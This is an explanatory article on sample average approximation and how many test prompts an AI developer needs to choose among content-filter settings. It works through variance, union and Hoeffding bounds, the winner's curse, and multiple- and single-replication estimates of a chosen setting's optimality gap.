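# How Many Tests an AI Safety Decision Needs: Bounds from Sample Average Approximation

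## Choosing a safety setting from a sample of tests

AI developers make many safety decisions, such as how strict a content filter should be or whether to release a new model, after testing the system on a finite set of prompts or agent tasks. Users will later send inputs that nobody tested, so the option that looked best in testing may do worse in use than one the developer rejected. How much worse it can be depends partly on the number of tests.

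Sample average approximation (SAA) is a method from stochastic optimization, the mathematics of choosing well when outcomes depend partly on chance. It replaces an average over all possible inputs, which nobody can compute, with an average over a sample, and selects the option that does best on that sample. Researchers have derived bounds on how far this option can fall short of the best one, and these bounds apply to AI testing wherever their assumptions hold.

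### Terms and symbols

A scenario, written $\xi$, is one test input, such as a prompt or a whole episode in which an AI agent carries out a task. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the randomness counts as part of the scenario, so that a scenario and a choice together fix the outcome. The decision set $X$ contains the options, and $x$ stands for one of them. The loss $G(x,\xi)$ is the cost of having chosen $x$ when $\xi$ occurs. Averaging the loss over the whole distribution of inputs gives the expected loss,

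$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}[G(x,\xi)].$$

The lowest expected loss that any option achieves is $v^* = \min_{x \in X} g(x)$. A developer who cannot compute $g(x)$ can collect $N$ scenarios $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ and compute the sample average

$$\hat g_N(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G(x,\xi_j).$$

SAA then means choosing the option $\hat x_N$ with the lowest sample average. In *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, Kleywegt and Shapiro study the case where $X$ is finite, as it usually is in AI testing. They call minimizing $g$ the "true" problem, to distinguish it from minimizing $\hat g_N$.

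AI evaluators have recently begun to make the same distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test set, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A safety decision normally concerns the wider population.

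The optimality gap of the chosen option is $g(\hat x_N) - v^*$, the expected loss it adds compared with the best option. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the decision maker will accept. Since an unlucky sample can always mislead, no finite number of tests makes a gap within the tolerance certain, and the decision maker also has to name an error probability $\alpha$, the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The guarantee then reads

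$$P\big(g(\hat x_N) - v^* \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The probability is over the random draw of test scenarios. If many developers each collected their own sample and followed the same procedure, at most a share $\alpha$ of them would choose an option outside the tolerance. The standard theory assumes the scenarios are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from one fixed distribution and no draw influences another.

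### A filter with twenty settings

Suppose a developer has a content filter with 20 settings. For each request, the filter either lets the model answer or refuses. The loss is 1 for a harmful answer, 0.2 for refusing a legitimate request, and 0 for correct handling.

The weight given to each kind of error is a judgment that no amount of testing can supply. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a paper on filters that screen the documents a language model retrieves before answering, similarly treats the ratio of the weights as an input from governance. It weights a missed attack at 1, 5, 10 or 20 times a wrongly blocked document. In the filter example the ratio is 5.

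Suppose also that any two settings treat at most 5% of requests differently. Their losses differ by at most 1 on those requests and are equal on the rest, so the mean square of the difference is at most $0.05 \times 1^2 = 0.05$. A variance never exceeds the mean square, so the variance of the loss difference between any two settings is also at most 0.05. This limit is cautious, since the same calculation would give $0.05 \times 0.2^2 = 0.002$ if all the requests treated differently were legitimate.

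The developer sets the error probability at 0.05 and the tolerance at 0.02, which is the loss from two extra harmful answers per hundred requests. Given the loss assigned to each kind of mistake, a setting whose only fault is refusing legitimate requests that the best setting answers adds a loss of at most $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$, which is within the tolerance. The developer therefore mainly needs to avoid settings that let through harmful requests that the best one stops.

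The variance is this low only if the developer runs every setting on the same prompts. *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming* (Shapiro, 2003) explains that the choice between two options depends only on the difference between their expected losses, and that a shared sample cancels the variation the two have in common. If two settings each let through a harmful answer on 10% of requests and never refuse a legitimate one, each loss has variance $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. With a separate set of prompts for each setting, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two, 0.18 (per prompt in each set), compared with at most 0.05 when the settings share their prompts.

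### Three meanings of "how many tests?"

The number of tests needed depends on whether the goal is to estimate a rate, compare two models or choose among options. The difference can be orders of magnitude.

Estimating a rate means measuring, for example, how often one model gives harmful answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as draws from a larger unseen population and gives the standard error of an observed rate $\bar s$ on $n$ questions as $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$. If a model gives harmful answers to 3% of 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.54 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 1.9% to 4.1%. Whether that is precise enough depends on how the developer will use the rate.

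For a comparison of two models, the size of the difference matters most. Miller also recommends running both models on the same questions, as does *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), and gives a formula for the number of questions needed. In its simplest form, with no randomness in the scores beyond the choice of questions, the formula is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2},$$

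where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the score difference, $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting, $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm, $\beta$ is the chance of missing a real difference, and the $z$ terms are the matching cut-off points of the normal distribution. With $\omega^2 = 1/9$, $\delta = 0.03$, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the answer is 969 questions.

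Choosing an option is in one respect easier than comparing two. Suppose the expected losses of two filter settings differ by 0.001. If the variance of their difference were at its limit of 0.05, the comparison formula would require about 390,000 prompts to detect that difference as reliably as in Miller's example. A developer with a tolerance of 0.02 does not need to detect it, because if one of the two settings is the best, the other is also acceptable. Choosing is harder in another respect, because any of the bad settings among the 20 might look good by luck, and the sample has to be large enough to guard against all of them at once.

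Some published advice gives the sample size for a reliable safety evaluation in runs per prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and it recommends at least three runs per prompt. This advice doesn't specify how many prompts to use. More runs give a firmer verdict on each prompt but no information about prompts outside the set.

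### Why the winning average is too good

The lowest sample average, $\hat v_N = \min_{x \in X} \hat g_N(x)$, looks like a natural estimate of the loss to expect in use. On average it is too low, or at best exactly right. The proof takes two lines:

$$\hat v_N \le \hat g_N(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v_N] \le \mathbb{E}[\hat g_N(x)] = g(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X, \text{ and so } \mathbb{E}[\hat v_N] \le v^*.$$

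The first line holds because a minimum cannot exceed any of the values it ranges over. The second line averages both sides over all possible samples. So the expected value of the minimum is at most the minimum of the expected values.

Suppose two settings disagree on 4% of requests, all harmful. The first setting wrongly answers half of these (2% of all requests), the second wrongly answers the other half, and both handle everything else correctly, so each has an expected loss of exactly 0.02. With a sample of one prompt, at most one setting can fail, so the lower of the two average losses is always 0. With 50 prompts, the expected value of the lower average is about 0.0095, less than half the true loss. It rises to about 0.016 with 500 prompts and about 0.019 with 5,000.

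*Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization*, a survey by Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan (2014), reports that the bias falls steadily as the sample size $N$ grows and tends to zero. When several options tie for best, it typically falls only as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so using a hundred times as many prompts removes nine tenths of it, which fits the figures above. Kleywegt and Shapiro add that the bias tends to be larger when many options are optimal or nearly optimal, as with a filter that has 20 similar settings.

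Where a high score is good, as on most AI benchmarks, the same effect inflates the winner's score, and statisticians call it the winner's curse. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. A company that can test many variants and publish only the best score gets an inflated rating even if the variants are equally good. The usual solution is to score the winner on fresh data. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) randomly splits each benchmark's tasks in half, then uses one half to pick the winner and the other to give it an unbiased score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that researchers who try several instructions on an unchanging model also need separate evaluation data, because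 selection alone distorts the score, even without any training.

A developer who underestimates how much harm a setting will let through may still have been right to choose it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, points out that regret, another name for the optimality gap, depends only on which option the experimenter selected, not on its estimated value. In the extreme case of the two tied settings, the winning average at 50 prompts is off by more than half, but the optimality gap is zero whichever setting wins. Estimators of the optimality gap even rely on the bias, which makes $\hat v_N$ a lower bound on $v^*$ on average.

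### What the theory assumes

The guarantee for the chosen option starts from four assumptions. In terms of the filter they are as follows.

1. The test prompts are independent draws. Fifty rewordings of one attack are not fifty independent prompts.
2. The draws come from the right distribution, the one that will produce requests in real use.
3. The developer fixes the decision set before seeing any results. A twenty-first setting, built to repair the failures that the test exposed, falls outside the guarantee.
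4. The distribution of requests does not depend on the setting chosen.

Textbooks state the last assumption in passing. *A Guide to Sample Average Approximation* (Kim, Pasupathy and Henderson, 2015) includes it in the definition of the problem, and its standard example shows why the assumption seldom causes trouble in operations research. A newsvendor decides how many papers to stock before knowing the day's demand, and the number stocked doesn't affect that demand. But people who want to get past a filter may change their requests once they learn what it blocks.

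AI researchers can meet the third assumption with some care. *ShiftGuard* (2026) studies image classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. It takes its candidate thresholds from 21 equally spaced points of the score distribution on a separate dataset, before using any labels from the calibration data. If the calibration images and the future images are i.i.d. draws from one population, then with probability at least 0.95 every candidate rule has an error rate below its computed bound. Because the bounds hold for all the candidates at once, the researchers can compare them all and choose whichever rule they prefer.

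The name SAA appears to come from a paper by Kleywegt and Shapiro, which was published with a third author as Homem-de-Mello, Shapiro and Kleywegt (2002). Others had already used the idea under the names "sample-path optimization" and "stochastic counterpart method", and Shapiro wrote in 2003 that its exact origin was hard to identify. Most of this work concerned problems in which the analyst knows the distribution and a computer can generate as many scenarios as needed. *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation* (2025), which is about which products a shop should offer, still works this way, so the analyst can get a more accurate answer by simulating more customers.

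Analysts later applied SAA to data they had collected and could not extend so easily. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014) point out in *Robust Sample Average Approximation* that SAA's strong guarantees are asymptotic, describing what happens as the sample grows without limit, and that similar guarantees do not typically hold for a finite sample. An AI developer is in much the same position, because nobody knows the distribution of future requests, and adding a prompt means collecting it, running the model and judging whether the answer was harmful. But the developer is choosing from a finite set of options, so a sufficient number of prompts can be calculated from the number of options, the variance, the tolerance and the error probability.

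## Choosing among twenty filter settings: how many prompts to collect in advance

In the filter example, a sample of 2,247 prompts is enough for 20 settings, a tolerance of 0.02 and an error probability of 0.05. The developer can calculate this number before collecting any prompts, given that the variance of the loss differences is at most 0.05. The calculation starts with the chance that one particular bad setting comes out ahead on the sample, then accounts for all the bad settings.

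### How often a bad setting wins by luck

Call a setting bad if its expected loss exceeds the lowest one by more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $x$ be a bad setting and $x^*$ a best one, and let

$$Y_j = G(x,\xi_j) - G(x^*,\xi_j)$$

be the extra loss from the bad setting on prompt $j$. The expected value of $Y_j$ is the bad setting's optimality gap, which is larger than $\varepsilon$. SAA can select $x$ only if its average loss on the sample is no higher than that of $x^*$, so the average of the $Y_j$ would have to be zero or less.

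Large deviations theory, the branch of probability that deals with how quickly such unlikely averages become rarer, gives a limit on the chance of this. For any $t>0$, the average of the $Y_j$ is zero or less exactly when $e^{-t(Y_1+\dots+Y_N)}$ is at least 1. A quantity that is never negative has a probability of reaching 1 that is no greater than its expected value. Because the prompts are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values, and so

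$$P\big(\bar Y_N \le 0\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t(Y_1+\dots+Y_N)}\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[e^{-tY}]\big)^N.$$

This holds for every $t$, so the best bound comes from the $t$ that minimizes $\mathbb{E}[e^{-tY}]$. That minimum is below 1, and each additional prompt multiplies the bound by it, so the chance of the mistake falls exponentially. Kleywegt and Shapiro describe this rate as, in a sense, the best possible.

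Suppose that on 3.5% of requests the bad setting answers a harmful prompt that the best one refuses, on 1.5% the reverse happens, and on the other 95% the two agree. The gap is then 0.02, which is exactly the tolerance. In this case $\mathbb{E}[e^{-tY}] = 0.95 + 0.035e^{-t} + 0.015e^{t}$, whose minimum is $0.95 + 2\sqrt{0.035 \times 0.015} \approx 0.99583$. The chance that the bad setting beats the best one in a test of $N$ prompts is at most $0.99583^N$, which is about 0.015 with 1,000 prompts and 0.0002 with 2,000. No other pair of settings that differ on at most 5% of requests and have a gap of at least 0.02 gives a higher bound.

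A developer rarely knows such percentages, so the general formula uses only the gap and the variance. When the gap $\mu$ is small, the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}[e^{-tY}]$ is close to $e^{-\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $Y$. The two are equal if $Y$ has a normal distribution. For other distributions, skewness and other features can make the exponent smaller, and replacing the 2 with a 3 allows for this. *Monte Carlo Simulation Approach to Stochastic Programming* (Shapiro, 2001) states the version with the 3 for small tolerances only. In the example, the exponent per prompt is about 0.0042, well above the 0.0027 that the formula with the 3 gives.

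### From one setting to twenty

The developer does not know which settings are bad, and any of them might get lucky. The union bound deals with this: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. There are at most $|X|$ bad settings, so

$$P\big(g(\hat x_N) - v^* > \varepsilon\big) \le |X|\, e^{-N\varepsilon^2/(3\sigma^2_{\max})},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\max}$ is the largest variance of $Y$ among the bad settings. (Since at least one setting is the best, at most 19 can be bad, but counting all 20 keeps the formula simple and costs little.) Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\alpha$ and solving for $N$ gives the number of prompts. Shapiro writes it in a slightly more general form:

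$$N \ge \frac{3\sigma^2_{\max}}{(\varepsilon-\delta)^2}\,\ln\frac{|X|}{\alpha}.$$

The new symbol $\delta$ is the precision to which the developer solves the sample problem. It matters in problems with so many options that a computer can find only an approximate minimum. With 20 settings the developer can simply compute all the averages and take the lowest, so $\delta = 0$ and

$$N \ge \frac{3 \times 0.05}{0.02^2}\,\ln\frac{20}{0.05} = 375 \times 5.991 \approx 2{,}247.$$

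A developer might still want a positive $\delta$ to have more settings to choose from. With $\delta = 0.005$, the developer can choose any setting whose sample average is within 0.005 of the lowest, perhaps one that runs faster, but the number of prompts to collect rises to 3,995. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan point out that this number keeps growing as $\delta$ approaches $\varepsilon$.

The other inputs have very different effects on the number:

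| Change to the example | Prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 2,247 |
| 200 settings instead of 20 | 3,111 |
| Error probability of 0.005 instead of 0.05 | 3,111 |
| Settings that differ on up to 10% of requests instead of 5% | 4,494 |
| Tolerance of 0.01 instead of 0.02 | 8,988 |

Choosing among ten times as many settings takes only 864 more prompts, because the number of prompts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of settings. A developer with ten rules, each of which can be on or off, has 1,024 possible filters and needs about 3,700 prompts. Twenty rules give over a million possible filters, but about 6,300 prompts are enough, provided that any two filters still differ on at most 5% of requests.

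The model needs to answer each prompt only once, because the filter setting doesn't change the answer, only whether the user sees it. The same 2,247 judged answers therefore work for all 20 settings.

### What the low variance saves

Suppose the developer knows only that every loss lies between 0 and 1. The difference $Y$ then lies between $-1$ and $1$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that uses only the range of a random quantity, limits the chance that a given bad setting wins to $e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$. Adding the chances as before gives

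$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|X|}{\alpha} \approx 29{,}958.$$

The number is much larger because, for all the developer knows, two settings might disagree on every request, with one failing where the other succeeds. The variance of $Y$ could then be as high as 1, 20 times the limit of 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality has a constant of 2 where the earlier formula has a 3, so the number of prompts rises by a factor of $20 \times 2/3$, or about 13. Knowing that the settings agree on 95% of requests reduces the number of prompts needed by nearly 28,000.

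*Some recent developments in stochastic programming* (Shapiro, 2008) gives a formula that covers the Hoeffding case. It has $2\sigma^2$ in place of $3\sigma^2_{\max}$ and applies when $Y$ is sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large deviations from its average are no more likely than for a normal variable with variance $\sigma^2$. Any difference that lies between $-1$ and $1$ meets this condition with $\sigma = 1$. The $\sigma^2$ in this condition can be much larger than the variance of $Y$, so a developer can't just put a variance of 0.05 into this formula.

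Working with differences in loss between settings also reduces the number of prompts needed. The proof in Kleywegt and Shapiro instead relies on the sample average of every option being close to its expected loss. For the filter, each average would have to be within 0.01 of the true value. If each loss had a variance of 0.09, as in the earlier comparison of shared and separate prompts, the developer would need about 18,000 prompts with the same constant of 3.

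### Settings on a continuous scale

Many filters have a threshold that the developer can place anywhere on a scale, so the decision set is infinite, and so is $\ln|X|$. The usual remedy is to cover the scale with a grid. This works if moving the threshold by a distance $d$ changes the expected loss by at most $Ld$, where $L$ is a finite number called the Lipschitz constant.

Let $n$ be the number of thresholds and $D$ the width of the range for each. A grid that has a point within a distance $\nu$ of every possible choice needs at most $(D/\nu)^n$ points. With $\nu = (\varepsilon-\delta)/(2L)$, restricting the choice to the grid costs at most $(\varepsilon-\delta)/2$, half of the available tolerance. The other half is left for sampling error, and halving a tolerance multiplies the number of prompts by four, which turns the 3 into a 12. The result, as Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan give it,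 is

$$N \ge \frac{12\,\sigma^2_{\max}}{(\varepsilon-\delta)^2}\left(n \ln\frac{2DL}{\varepsilon-\delta} - \ln\alpha\right).$$

(Shapiro's version has the denominator inside the logarithm squared, apparently a misprint.)

For one threshold between 0 and 1, with $L = 1$ and the other figures as before, the grid has 100 points and the formula gives 11,402 prompts. Splitting the tolerance in half simplifies the algebra but requires more prompts than necessary here. A grid of 1,000 points uses at most 0.001 of the tolerance and leaves 0.019 for sampling error, so the finite formula gives about 4,100 prompts. The extra grid points add few prompts for the same reason that extra settings do.

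The derivation covers a developer who chooses among the grid points. Shapiro's 2008 version, which allows a choice anywhere on the scale, also assumes that the loss on each prompt changes gradually with the setting. Filter thresholds violate this assumption because the loss on a prompt jumps when the threshold passes that prompt's score. The expected loss can still be smooth, since different prompts have different scores, but the assumption applies to each prompt separately. It is therefore safer to write down the grid in advance and choose only from it.

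Each additional threshold adds the same number of prompts. With five thresholds, say one for each of five kinds of harm, the formula gives about 39,000 prompts. Some problems do require a sample that grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, $n$. Shapiro constructs a family of them in which the best choice is the zero vector and sampling error moves the SAA choice away from it in all $n$ directions at once. In the limiting case, the sample has to be larger than about $n\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ for the SAA choice to fall within the tolerance, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the randomness in each direction.

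### Near-ties and the knapsack experiments

The finite formula assumes that some setting has a gap only just above the tolerance. If every unacceptable setting were at least 0.03 worse than the best, the developer could replace 0.02 with 0.03 and would need only 999 prompts. Kleywegt and Shapiro use the distance between the tolerance and the nearest unacceptable option to measure how well conditioned a problem is, meaning how easily a sample can separate acceptable options from unacceptable ones. Nobody knows this distance before solving the problem, so the formula uses the tolerance itself.

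Near-ties matter most when the goal is to find the single best setting. If the runner-up among the 20 settings is worse by 0.001, the formula gives about 899,000 prompts for selecting the best one with an error probability of 0.05.

Kleywegt and Shapiro tested this on a knapsack problem, in which a contractor chooses which of several projects to take on. Each project has a known reward but needs an uncertain amount of a limited resource, and the contractor pays a penalty of 4 for every unit beyond the available capacity. Some versions had 10 projects and others had 20, giving 1,024 or about a million possible selections. For each size, the researchers chose one version to be hard, with many selections nearly as good as the best, and generated five more at random. Because the resource needs were normally distributed, they could calculate the true value of every selection and see exactly how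 good each SAA choice was.

For each sample size, the study drew 1,000 independent samples, solved the problem on each, and counted how often the choice was optimal or within a given percentage of optimal. The share of choices within 5% of the best value rose quickly with sample size in both the hard and the random versions. The share that was exactly optimal rose much more slowly in the hard versions, and somewhat more slowly with 20 projects than with 10.

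In a second experiment, the sample size increased in stages up to 1,000. Finding the optimal selection took two runs with samples of 20 on one random version with 10 projects, and six runs with samples of 120 on the hard version with 10 projects. On the hard version with 20 projects, none of the 270 runs found the optimal selection, although three found the second best.

Increasing the number of decisions tends to produce near-ties by itself. Kleywegt and Shapiro illustrate this with $k$ switches that should all be off, each adding a fixed penalty when on. If the penalties add up to 1, at least one is $1/k$ or less, so with 20 switches there is always another choice within 0.05 of the best.

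These results support stating a tolerance rather than looking for the best setting. They come from a problem where the researchers could draw fresh samples at will and the resource needs had no rare extreme values.

### A rare outcome that changes the answer

Even with three options, the sample may need to be arbitrarily large. Kleywegt and Shapiro show this with an example that has a common and a rare kind of scenario. The rare kind has probability $1/(k+1)$ for some $k > 0$, and a negative loss is a gain.

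| Option | Loss in a common scenario | Loss in a rare scenario | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $2k$ | $k/(k+1)$ |
| $0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $1$ | $2$ | $-k$ | $k/(k+1)$ |

Option 0 is the best. Option $-1$ resembles a lax policy that brings a small benefit every day and occasionally causes a disaster. Option 1 is like expensive insurance, with a steady cost and a large payout.

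If $k = 1{,}000$, about one scenario in a thousand is rare. If the sample contains no rare scenario, option $-1$ has an average loss of $-1$ and is chosen. If it contains at least one, the average loss of option 1 is at most $(2(N-1)-1{,}000)/N$. This is negative for any sample of up to 500 scenarios, so option 1 has a lower average loss than option 0. A sample of 500 or fewer therefore always leads to a wrong choice. In general, the sample must be larger than $k/2$ to have any chance of leading to a right one. There is no upper limit on $k$, so there is none on the required sample size.

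The example is consistent with the formula, because the variance of the loss difference between options $-1$ and 0 is about $4k$. With $k = 1{,}000$, a tolerance of 0.9 and an error probability of 0.05, the formula gives about 61,000 scenarios. But the example shows that the number of options is a poor guide to the sample size if the variance can take any value.

In the filter example no loss exceeds 1, so the Hoeffding figure of 29,958 prompts is enough in any case. That figure no longer applies if the developer counts certain harmful answers, such as working instructions for a weapon, as 1,000 ordinary ones. If two settings differ on such answers in only one request in 100,000, this adds $1{,}000^2/100{,}000 = 10$ to the mean square of the loss difference. The limit on the variance then rises from 0.05 to about 10, and the number of prompts needed rises by a factor of roughly 200. A large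 increase is expected because harm this rare takes on the order of 100,000 prompts to appear even once.

Swamy and Shmoys (2008), in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for 2-stage Stochastic Optimization*, make a related criticism of the formula. They study problems in which someone buys capacity in advance and can buy more at the last minute for a higher price. The variance in the formula can grow unreasonably large as such a problem gets larger, so they derive a bound that instead uses the largest ratio $\lambda$ of last-minute to advance prices, which is easier to find out than a variance. They cite an earlier proof that the dependence on $\lambda$ is unavoidable. *Sampling Bounds for Stochastic Optimization* (2005) reaches a similar result by methods closer to the original ones, and its proof also covers decisions in whole numbers.

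For losses with no upper limit, such as the financial damage an AI agent might cause, the exponential averages in the derivation may be infinite. *Sample Average Approximation with Heavier Tails I* (Oliveira and Thompson, 2017) derives finite-sample bounds for such cases that need only a finite variance and some continuity of the loss.

### Is the formula of practical use?

The developer has to know the variance $\sigma^2_{\max}$ before testing, but Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan mention that it can be hard to estimate. Underestimating it can remove the guarantee entirely. If the settings actually differ on 10% of requests, the variance may be 0.10, and the formula's upper bound on the chance of failure with 2,247 prompts then rises from 0.05 to 1.

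A filter is a favourable case because the developer can measure how often the settings differ without judging any answers. The developer only has to run the filter on a log of past requests and count those that some settings would refuse and others would allow. If each stricter setting refuses everything that a laxer one refuses, comparing the strictest with the laxest is enough.

Suppose these two settings differ on 200 of 5,000 independently drawn requests, or 4%. The true share is then below 5% with more than 99% confidence. If the developer allows an error probability of 0.01 for this step, 0.04 remains for the choice of setting, and the number of prompts rises from 2,247 to 2,331. This would be harder when choosing between two models, because the developer would have to judge the answers of both to learn how often their losses differ.

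The other common complaint is that the formula's numbers are too large. Shapiro himself calls it "too conservative to be used for practical calculations", and Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan agree. For the filter, using the exact limit of $0.99583^N$ per setting would reduce the number of prompts from 2,247 to 1,433. If the sample averages followed a normal distribution, about 985 would be enough. The union bound also adds up the bad settings' chances of winning as if no two ever won on the same sample, but similar settings tend to look better than they are on the same samples.

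The difference is larger with only two options. Shapiro shows that if the loss difference is normally distributed, a sample slightly larger than $z_\alpha^2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, where $z_\alpha$ is the normal cut-off point for $\alpha$. With the filter's figures, that is 339 prompts, compared with 1,384 from the general formula.

How much this matters depends on how much time and effort each test takes. If a prompt runs in a few seconds and an automatic grader judges the answer, it is worth running an extra thousand prompts to get a guarantee that doesn't rely on a normal approximation. If the tests are agent episodes that take hours and need expert review, having to run two or three times as many may determine whether the testing happens at all.

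Shapiro's reply to the complaint is that the formula still shows how the required sample grows. This helps in deciding how to use prompts. With 8,988 prompts, the developer in the example can halve the tolerance to 0.01. If the tolerance stayed at 0.02, the same prompts would instead let the developer choose among more than a billion settings, provided that all the settings were fixed in advance and any two differed on at most 5% of requests.

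## Checking a setting already chosen: estimates of the optimality gap

The sample sizes in the previous section rest on worst-case assumptions that the developer makes before testing. A developer who has already chosen a filter setting can instead collect fresh prompts and estimate how much worse that setting is than the best of the 20. The setting can come from any source, such as an earlier test or an older version of the product, as long as the fresh prompts played no part in choosing it.

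### An estimate that errs on the high side

Call the chosen setting the candidate and write it $c$. Its optimality gap is $g(c) - v^*$. The average loss of the candidate on the fresh prompts estimates the first term. Nobody knows the second term, so the lowest average among all 20 settings on the same prompts takes its place. The estimated gap is

$$D_N = \hat g_N(c) - \hat v_N.$$

Since $\hat v_N$ is too low on average, $D_N$ is too high on average, so an upper limit based on it is conservative. With few prompts, the overstatement can be large. In the earlier example of two tied settings, the true gap is zero whichever one is the candidate, but the estimate from 500 prompts averages about 0.0036.

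Scoring all the settings on the same prompts keeps $D_N$ from being negative, because the candidate is one of the settings in the minimum. It also cancels the variation the settings share. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan describe an alternative that uses one sample for the candidate's loss and another for the lowest loss. This can work better if the two losses are nearly uncorrelated and the candidate is easy to test on a very large sample, but the losses of filter settings that agree on 95% of requests are far from uncorrelated.

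### Thirty batches

Because it contains a minimum, $D_N$ need not follow a normal distribution even in large samples, so the usual error formula for an average doesn't apply to it directly. The multiple replications procedure of Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, gets around this by repeating the whole estimate. The developer collects $M$ separate batches of $N$ fresh prompts, computes the estimated gap in each batch, and treats the $M$ results as independent measurements. If they have mean $\bar D$ and standard deviation $s_D$, then with a confidence of approximately $1-\alpha$,

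$$g(c) - v^* \le \bar D + t\,\frac{s_D}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

Here $t$ is the cut-off point of Student's t distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. It is slightly larger than the normal cut-off because the standard deviation is estimated. Analysts usually use 20 or 30 batches.

Suppose the developer runs 30 batches of 500 prompts, and the estimated gaps have a mean of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.008. For 95% confidence $t$ is 1.699, so the upper limit is

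$$0.012 + 1.699 \times \frac{0.008}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.0145.$$

This is below the tolerance of 0.02, so the developer can keep the setting.

About 0.0025 of the limit is an allowance for sampling error, and the other 0.012 combines the true gap with the overstatement, in unknown proportions. Bayraksan and Morton (2009), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling*, recommend different remedies depending on which part makes a limit too high. More batches reduce the sampling error, and larger batches reduce the overstatement. If the candidate is much worse than the best setting, only a different candidate will help.

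They also describe a correction that needs no new data. It compares the estimated gaps from whole, half and quarter batches to see how quickly the overstatement shrinks as batches grow, then subtracts part of the remaining overstatement. It subtracts only part because subtracting too much would make the limit invalid. For the two tied settings, its simplest version would lower the average estimate from 0.0036 to about 0.0030.

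### One sample instead of thirty

Bayraksan and Morton (2005), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, showed that a single sample can be enough. Let $\hat x_N$ be the setting with the lowest average loss on the fresh prompts, and let $s_N$ be the standard deviation, across prompts, of the difference $G(c,\xi_j) - G(\hat x_N,\xi_j)$. The single replication procedure gives the upper limit

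$$D_N + z_\alpha \frac{s_N}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

This works even though $D_N$ is not normal. The lowest sample average is no higher than the sample average of the truly best setting, so $D_N$ is at least as large as the candidate's average extra loss over the best setting on the same sample. That extra loss is an ordinary average, so it is approximately normal in large samples. The weak point is $s_N$, which is computed from the comparison with the setting that had the lowest sample average, and that setting may not be the best one.

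The averaged two-replication procedure makes this less of a problem. The developer divides the $N$ prompts at random into two halves, computes an estimated gap and a standard deviation in each, and uses

$$\frac{D_1 + D_2}{2} + \frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt{N}}\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{2}}.$$

Each half can have a different winner, so a single misleading one has less influence on the result.

Bayraksan and Morton tested the procedures on a newsvendor problem with a known answer. The vendor buys papers for 5 and sells them for 15, and demand is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10. The best order is 6.67 and earns 33.3 on average. The candidate was an order of 8.775, which earns 30. The researchers computed 10,000 upper limits with the 30-batch procedure and 100,000 with each of the others, and counted how often the limit was at least as large as the true gap. This share, called the coverage,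 should have been 90%.

| Procedure | Demand values used | Coverage, $n = 50$ | Coverage, $n = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple replications | 30 batches of $n$ | 98.7% | 92.7% |
| Single replication | $n$ | 87.6% | 89.7% |
| Averaged two-replication | $n$, in two halves | 92.7% | 90.5% |

The first procedure looks safest, but it used 30 times as much data as the others, and its coverage is above 90% mainly because small batches overstate the gap. The single replication procedure fell short of 90% because it relies on an estimated standard deviation, $s_N$. When the researchers replaced $s_N$ with the true value, coverage at $n = 50$ rose from 87.6% to 95.3%. Samples that gave a small estimated gap also tended to give a small standard deviation, so the limit included too little margin when the gap was most likely to be underestimated.

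### When the new sample repeats the mistake

If the candidate also has the lowest average on the fresh prompts, then $\hat x_N = c$, and the procedure compares the candidate with itself. The estimated gap and the standard deviation are then both zero, so the upper limit is zero. That is correct if the candidate is the best option, but if the fresh sample has repeated an earlier mistake, the developer gets a false assurance that no other option is better.

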